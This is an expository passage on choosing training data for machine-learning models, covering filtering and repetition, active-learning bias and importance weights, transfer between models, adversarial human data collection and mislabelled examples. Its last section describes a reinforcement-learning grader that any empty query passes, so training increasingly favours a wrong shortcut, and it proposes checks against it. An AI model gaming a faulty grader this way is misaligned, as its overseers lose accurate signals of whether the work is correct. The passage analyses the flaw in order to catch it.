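A long training run repeats a pruned data set more often because the set is smaller. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) tested how this repetition affects the results of a popular filter for captioned web pictures. The filter keeps only pairs whose caption closely matches the picture according to an existing model, which leaves about 10% of the data. They started from 128 million pairs and trained networks on 32 million to 640 million pairs, counting repeats.

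After training on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the network given filtered data had seen each pair ten times and was 7.5 percentage points more accurate, averaged over 18 tests, than one trained on everything. Beyond about 450 million, or 35 views of each filtered pair, the network trained on unfiltered data was more accurate. A comparison of stricter and looser filters gave the same pattern. At 32 million, keeping the best-scoring 10–20% of pairs worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. At 640 million, the order was reversed.

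To illustrate the mechanism, suppose the shop has 100,000 excellent photos, 300,000 middling ones and 600,000 poor ones. Suppose also that the model learns 3 units from its first view of an excellent photo, 1.5 from a middling one and 0.5 from a poor one, and that each repeat view adds 70% as much as the view before. The table gives the total learnt, in hundreds of thousands of units.

| Photos seen, counting repeats | Excellent only | Excellent and middling | Everything |
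|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | **5.1** | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 800,000 | 9.4 | **12.8** | 8.4 |
| 4 million | 10.0 | 24.3 | **26.6** |

The best photos to train on depend on the training budget. After 40 passes through the excellent photos, the model has nothing left to learn from them, but it can still learn something from a poor photo it is seeing for the fourth time.

Goyal and colleagues build the same idea into a scaling law. They give each pool of data its own exponent and assume that the exponent halves after a certain number of repeats. With an exponent of 0.2, doubling the data lowers the removable error by 13%. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling lowers it by 7%. Measuring each pool separately lets them predict which mixture suits a given budget without training on the mixtures. The crossing point at 35 views may not be universal. Their networks learn by comparing every picture with every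 caption, so a pool ten times larger offers a hundred times as many comparisons, and repetition might take much longer to hurt.

This is a problem for filters applied once, before training. Methods that rescore examples during training, such as RHO-LOSS and JEST, suffer less from it because they stop choosing photos the model has already learnt. But most developers filter in advance, and a filter tuned on small trial runs tends to be too strict for the full run.

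### Instruction and reasoning data for language models

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model on requests paired with good responses. Developers usually choose the examples once. *Active Learning for Scalable Data Selection in Instruction Tuning*, a short paper from 2026, instead uses a much smaller model to choose the examples and updates the selection several times during training. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, this method matched or beat random selection on a range of benchmarks while using fewer examples. Beating random selection doesn't establish that choosing repeatedly is better than choosing well once.

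More detailed figures exist for reasoning examples, where each response is a long worked solution. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, score a solution using the model's entropy at each token, which measures how unsure the model is about what comes next. Most tokens are predictable, so the score adds up the entropy of only the most uncertain 0.5%, on the theory that these mark the points where the reasoning could have gone several ways. Computing the score requires no training.

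They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on different subsets of a public collection and tested it on seven sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 31.8% |
| Random 20% | 23.9% |
| Longest 20% | 29.1% |
| Lowest-scoring 20% | 11.8% |
| Highest-scoring 20% | 31.3% |
| Highest-scoring 20%, chosen by a 0.6-billion-parameter model | 30.2% |
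| Highest-scoring 80% | 34.6% |

Training on a chosen fifth of the examples worked almost as well as training on all of them, and scored 7.5 points higher than training on a random fifth. Dropping only the lowest-scoring fifth gave the best result. When a small model with a thirteenth of the large model's parameters chose the examples, the score was only about a point lower than when the large model chose them itself.

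Length explains much of this. The score adds up the entropies of a fixed share of the tokens, so it sums 100 entropies for a solution of 20,000 tokens and 20 for one of 4,000. Choosing the longest fifth of the solutions recovers 5.2 of the 7.5 points. The chosen fifth also contains more than a fifth of the text. If the chosen solutions are twice as long as average, training on them takes two fifths of the computation, and the saving is 2.5 times instead of five. A random subset with the same number of tokens would be a fairer baseline than one with the same number of examples.

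Helper models take resources to prepare and run, but researchers seldom report how much. *Data-Efficient Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 papers on training language models with less data. Of the 87 that relied on a helper model, only 17 reported these resources. The survey covered 98 papers on fine-tuning and 18 on pretraining, so most of the evidence comes from the stage that uses less data.

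### One run and the speed of the field

If a new way of choosing data halves the computation needed for a given capability, a developer can either save the other half or use it to train a better model. We can infer little from this about how fast AI as a whole will improve.

A saving of this kind happens once. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, collects three estimates of how fast the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls, and they come to roughly three- or fourfold a year. At threefold a year, a method that halves the computation equals about eight months of progress. Raising the yearly rate would take a further improvement of the same size every year. The gain in capability is also smaller than the gain in efficiency. With an exponent of 0.095, making every document as useful as two lowers the loss by about 6%. And a saving, even the projected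 thousandfold saving in human choices, speeds up the field only if the resource it saves was limiting progress.

The main published estimates of algorithmic progress can't show how much of past progress came from choosing data better. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, algorithmic progress is typically whatever growth in capability is left over after accounting for computation, so better data, network designs and optimisers are all counted together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites an estimate that this remainder was worth more than four orders of magnitude over ten years, compared with seven from added computation, and notes that a precise breakdown is "largely unknown".

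Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that progress is about 1.6-fold a year when the data and the model size are held fixed. Dividing the threefold total by 1.6 leaves a factor of 1.9, but a co-author warns against attributing this remainder to data in an online comment, *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*. Their method measures loss, and many useful innovations don't show up in loss, so the remainder could include a good deal besides data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that data account for a large fraction of the total, but it relies on the writer's experience and offers no detailed evidence.

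The closest thing to a measurement is an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). Patel and Han trained combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of $10^{19}$ operations, newer data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Over six years, that is about 1.5-fold a year from data and 1.2-fold a year from model designs.

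Selection accounts for only part of the factor of 12. The 2019 collection held about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the 2025 collections draw on scrapes of the whole web and use better text extraction as well as better filters. The amount of text probably contributed little. By the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, $10^{19}$ operations train a model of about 300 million parameters on six billion tokens, which the 2019 collection could have supplied. So most of the gain probably came from a better mix of text, which is partly due to filtering. Nobody has measured how much filtering contributed, but an experiment could do so by applying the 2019 and 2025 filters to the same raw scrape.

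It would also have to use larger models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations, which is ten million times as many as this experiment used. Patel and Han themselves suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. Strict filtering would force such models to train on the same text dozens of times, and Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that this would hurt them.

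Loss curves from developers don't isolate the effect of choosing data well either, because they combine every cause of improvement. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models over time, in response to a similar curve from OpenAI. Pretraining loss also leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds, including any benefit from choosing its tasks well. That omission matters because *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates that open reasoning models with equal pretraining loss still improve about half as fast as the best open models do overall.

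When Fan and Jaggi chose text to suit a set of benchmarks, accuracy on benchmarks improved while the loss on ordinary web text got worse. The model would seem to have got worse if judged by web-text loss alone.

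## How chosen data change what a model learns

Every selection score changes the mix of training examples, so it affects what a model learns as well as how quickly. It also distorts any figure calculated from the chosen examples, including the model's error rate.

### An error rate from the hardest photos

Suppose the shop's classifier is unsure about 1,000 of its 10,000 unlabelled photos and gets 40% of those wrong. It is confident about the other 9,000 and gets 2% wrong. Its true error rate across all 10,000 photos is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%.

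The selection program mostly picks uncertain photos, so the staff label 150 of them and 50 of the others. The classifier is wrong about 60 of the uncertain photos and one of the others. Its error rate on the labelled photos is 61/200, or 30.5%, which is five times the true rate.

Weighting the labelled photos corrects this bias, as it did for Katharopoulos and Fleuret's gradients. Uncertain photos make up 10% of the pool but 75% of the labels, so each gets a weight of 0.10/0.75 = 0.133. Each confident photo gets a weight of 0.90/0.25 = 3.6. The 200 labelled photos include 60 errors on uncertain photos and 1 on a confident photo, so the weighted error rate is (60 × 0.133 + 1 × 3.6)/200 = 5.8%.

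The corrected figure is right on average but imprecise, because one more mistake among the confident photos would raise it by 1.8 points. Its standard error is 1.8 points, so labelling 200 random photos would have measured the error rate slightly better, with a standard error of 1.7 points. A milder preference for uncertain photos, with 56 of them and 144 confident ones, would have cut the standard error to 1.2 points.

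In theory the gain can be much larger. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) proves that if the chance of drawing each photo were proportional to its loss, the weighted average would exactly equal the average loss of the whole pool, however few photos the staff labelled. A photo with twice the loss would have half the weight, so every photo would contribute the same amount. Nobody can do this in practice, because computing the losses requires the labels.

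They also derive weights for the usual case, in which the program never draws the same photo twice. The weight of the $m$-th photo drawn is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right),$$

where $N$ is the size of the pool, $M$ the number of labels and $q_m$ the probability of drawing that photo at that point. Under random choice, $q_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ and every weight is 1. In the shop's example, the first photo drawn gets a weight of 0.15 if it is uncertain and 3.55 if it is confident. As the staff label more of the pool, all the weights move towards 1.

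The weights can't fully correct the bias from BALD or core-set selection, because these methods always take the top-ranked photos. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing photos at random a small share of the time.

### Why the weights rarely help a neural network

The same distortion affects training, because the program minimises the average loss over a set with too many hard photos. Farquhar and colleagues show this by fitting a straight line to curved data. Active learning picked unusual points, which pulled the line towards them. With the weights, fitting to a few points gave nearly the same line as fitting to the whole labelled pool.

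Farquhar and colleagues trained a network with about 80,000 parameters on handwritten digits, after making some digits rarer and some labels wrong. Weighting the training examples removed the bias caused by choosing them, but the network trained this way was slightly less accurate on the test set. In three variations of the experiment, results with weighting were similar to or slightly worse than results without it.

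Overfitting may explain why weights that correct for the choice of training examples can help a straight-line model but not a neural network. A network does better on the photos it trained on than on new ones, so its training loss underestimates its loss on new photos. Choosing hard photos pushes the training loss too high. With few labels, these two errors partly cancel, and the weights remove only the second. A straight line hardly overfits, so it has almost no first error to offset the second.

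In *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation on depth uncertainty networks, which favour simple functions when data are scarce and so overfit less. The weights should therefore have helped, but they made almost no difference. Murray and colleagues think the weights add variance, which cancels the benefit of removing the bias. However, they contradict themselves about whether the selection bias was larger or smaller than the overfitting bias, which weakens the test.

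The weights may also have little effect because a flexible network can fit every labelled photo almost perfectly, and multiplying a loss near zero by 3.6 barely changes it. They matter more when fitting a straight line, which can't fit all the points, because they affect which ones it misses. The shop can therefore usually train without the weights, but it still needs them, or a separate random sample, to measure how well the classifier works.

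### Data tied to the model that chose them

The 2,000 photos that the shop labelled because they confused its old network may not help a new one.

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether texts chosen by one model help train another. They used a support vector machine, which draws a boundary using word counts, and two types of neural network. Each model chose texts from four data sets, using uncertainty, a committee or BALD, and then trained on its own choices and those of the other models.

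Models trained on texts they had chosen did better than models trained on the same number of random texts in 60.9% of cases. When another model had chosen the texts, the figure was 37.5%. On film reviews, with a fifth of the pool labelled, one network reached 67.2% accuracy with random texts, 67.0% with its own choices and 65.1% with those of a support vector machine. Even a model's own choices were therefore not reliably better than random ones. Results were better for marking the names of people and places in text, where another model's choices matched or beat random ones in every reported case.

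Data chosen by one pretrained language model transfer more successfully to another. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) had three related models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, choose 1,500 texts each from four data sets, then trained each model on the others' choices. The table shows how often the transferred data did significantly better or worse than random data over the whole learning curve.

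| Selection method | Better than random | No clear difference | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| Core-set | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| BADGE | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 40 | 15 | 17 |

Most of the failures came early. With the first 500 labels left out, 56 of the 72 transfers beat random data, only five did worse, and entropy nearly caught up with BADGE. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that the models draw similar overall boundaries between categories but are most uncertain at different points along them. Entropy picks many texts near one uncertain point at a time, whereas BADGE spreads each batch along the whole boundary.

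They also measured the mismatch between the texts that two models would choose at each step. Transfer was better when the mismatch was smaller, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations between −0.11 and −0.38. The mismatch depended more on the selection method than on the pair of models. A team that expects to replace its network should therefore prefer a method that combines uncertainty with variety, and be most cautious with small labelled sets. It should also expect poorer transfer if the new model works very differently, as Lowell and colleagues' models did.

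A score based on an example's content should transfer between models more easily than one based on a single model's uncertainty. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Data Selection Strategy for Million-Scale Multi-Modal Instruction-Tuning* (2025), seven-billion-parameter models scored and selected image-text examples, and the selected set kept its advantage when used to train a model 14 times smaller. Importance weights may also help, since they restore the original mixture of examples whichever model did the choosing, but according to *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022), they add variance here too.

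### Examples written to defeat the model

Adversarial collection ties the data to a model on purpose. People write new examples that the current model gets wrong, as workers do on Dynabench. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used this method for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Each round went as follows:

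1. A writer receives a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and writes a statement to match.
2. The model predicts the label, and the writer sees its probabilities. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
3. If the model is wrong, two other people check the label, and a third settles any disagreement.
4. The researchers train a stronger model on the new examples and start the next round with it.

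Three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples. Nie and colleagues then replaced part of an ordinary training set with these examples, keeping the set the same size. RoBERTa's accuracy on adversarial examples rose from 48.0% to 73.3% for the first round, from 24.8% to 42.4% for the second and from 31.1% to 40.5% for the third. Its accuracy on ordinary examples changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

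The adversarial test sets contain only mistakes by the models that writers were trying to fool, so they are unusually hard for those models. After training on all the data, BERT scored 57% on the first round, which was written to fool it, and RoBERTa scored 74%. On the third round, written to fool RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 44% and XLNet, a different model, scored 48%. These test sets are therefore a poor way to rank models. For a later round on Dynabench, Kiela and colleagues had writers try to fool two models of different designs, partly to keep the examples from fitting one design too closely.

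#### A randomised comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved (*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*). All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages, and workers earned a 15-cent bonus for each question that fooled the model. The training sets compared were the same size.

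Training on the adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa answered 21.9% of one such test exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. But on nine of 12 question sets from other sources, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions, and on six of those nine the gap was more than ten points. On biomedical questions, it scored 35.1% after ordinary training and 23.5% after adversarial training.

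The way people wrote the questions explains some of this. BERT seems to have been good at questions about dates and people, so workers avoided them. Each held-out set had 1,130 questions, of which 148 began with "when" in the ordinary set and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. A model trained on the adversarial set saw too few ordinary questions of this kind, which is selection bias again, this time introduced by people.

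Models usually did better when trained on a random sample of all the questions the adversarial group wrote than when trained only on the ones that fooled BERT. Adding the adversarial questions to 23,100 existing ones also reduced the harm on many of the tests. Teams that collect such examples should mix them with ordinary data.

#### Twenty rounds

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when the collection continues for longer. They limited the task to ten passages so that they could afford 20 rounds. One group of workers tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote statements with no model.

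Ordinary statements trained the most accurate model for the first four rounds, but by round 20 the order had reversed. On about 1,000 statements written by experts, the model trained on statements written to fool an updated model was 84.4% accurate, compared with an average of 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements. The adversarial statements cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues considered them better value because accuracy with ordinary statements soon levelled off.

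The advantage also held for a different model. ALBERT, a newer model, reached 83.1% when trained on ordinary statements, 84.6% when trained on those written against the fixed model and 85.8% when trained on those written against the updated one. The gap was smaller than for the original model, as one would expect if some of the benefit depended on the model in the loop.

These results conflict less with Kaushik and colleagues' than they seem to. Wallace's expert test used the same ten passages as the training data. On test sets from other sources, the three models, each trained on a different kind of statement, did about equally well, and no better than the model they started from. Many rounds of adversarial collection can cover one subject more thoroughly, but neither study found an improvement on ordinary questions about other subjects. The early lead for ordinary data also fits Kaushik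 and colleagues' results, since they collected only one round.

### The held-out set and rare groups

If one in 100 of a shop's photos shows a sari, some selection rules can favour saris and others can drop them. In RHO-LOSS, people decide what matters when they assemble the held-out set.

Selecting photos by loss increases the share of saris in training. After a few epochs the network handles ordinary coats well but still gets saris wrong, because it has seen few of them. A random batch of 320 photos contains about three saris. If all three are among the 32 photos with the highest losses, and the network trains only on those 32, saris make up about 10% of its training examples instead of 1%.

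Selecting by reducible loss can instead pass over rare examples. A held-out set of 1,000 photos contains about ten saris, too few for the reference model to learn them. If its loss on a sari photo is 2.0 and the main model's is 2.3, the photo scores the difference, 0.3, and ranks below a misclassified coat that scores 0.8. If adding 200 saris to the held-out set lowers the reference loss to 0.5, the same photo scores 1.8 and ranks above the coat. JEST's reference model, trained on curated data, steered selection in the same way.

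Mindermann and colleagues treat the low score for rare photos as an advantage, because such photos are less relevant to the held-out set. They are right about average accuracy, but that average changes little even when a model gets much worse on a group that makes up 1% of the test. If accuracy on saris fell from 90% to 50%, the shop's overall accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points.

In the experiments already described, loss selection over-sampled rare classes, while Sorscher and colleagues' pruning reduced their share of the data. These are counts of the examples each method chose, so they don't show how well the trained models performed on those classes. That question is more important, and there is little evidence on it. Xia and colleagues report that giving labellers more examples from the minority class can improve a model's performance on it, but they describe bias and fairness in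 active learning as an active research area.

The shop can check for this itself by labelling perhaps 100 saris separately, which would measure the model's accuracy on them with a standard error of three to five points. Its usual random test set wouldn't be enough, because a sample of 200 photos would contain about two saris.

### Flawed examples rise to the top

A selection program may not distinguish a wrong label or an ambiguous question from a mistake the model can learn from. The problem grows as models improve, because they make fewer real mistakes while the number of flawed examples stays about the same.

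In *Adversarial NLI*, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 29.7% of statements in the first round and 16.6% in the second. Human checkers confirmed a model error on only 18.3% of statements in the first round and 8.1% in the second. Confirmed errors fell by more than half and unconfirmed ones by only a quarter, so the share of disagreements that checkers did not confirm rose from 38% to 51%. Some of the unconfirmed cases had the wrong label, and others were open to argument.

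Nie and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of confirmed and unconfirmed examples, and the confirmed ones were much more useful. In the later rounds, models trained on the unconfirmed ones were no more accurate than guessing.

A small panel of checkers can remove most flaws if its members err independently. If each checker is right 90% of the time, a majority of three will wrongly approve a flawed statement about 2.8% of the time. Ambiguous statements tend to mislead all the checkers in the same way, which makes their errors less independent. When an expert reviewed 500 of the confirmed examples from each round, 3–4% were still ambiguous or had a debatable label.

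Stricter checks discard more examples. Wallace and colleagues kept a statement only if three checkers agreed or, after a disagreement, four out of five did. They discarded 37% of the statements written against an updated model and 30% of the ordinary ones. Kaushik and colleagues saved money by checking about a fifth of the questions and discarding all the work of anyone who got at least 20% of the checked ones wrong. A few questions that broke the rules, such as ones about the passage's layout, still got through.

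Reinforcement learning can have the same problem without any human labels. Suppose the shop's program grades the query "list every customer who returned a coat in March" by running it on a test database in which nobody returned a coat that month. Any query that returns nothing passes, even if it is wrong. At first the model's queries wrongly return some customers, so every attempt fails and the task's success variance is zero. Then one attempt in eight returns nothing. The success variance rises to 0.11, and the program schedules the task more often. Training makes empty results more common, and when half the attempts pass, the task has the maximum score of 0.25. It loses priority only once nearly every attempt passes this way. A selector that rewards progress, such as Actor-Curator, would also favour the task, because the success rate is rising.

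The shop can make the trick fail by running each query on several databases with different contents. It can also have staff read successful attempts, starting with the tasks that the program ranks highest. If 100 of its 10,000 tasks have faulty graders and half of those are among the top 200, reading one successful attempt at each of the 200 could expose up to 50 faults. A random sample of 200 tasks would include only about two with faulty graders.
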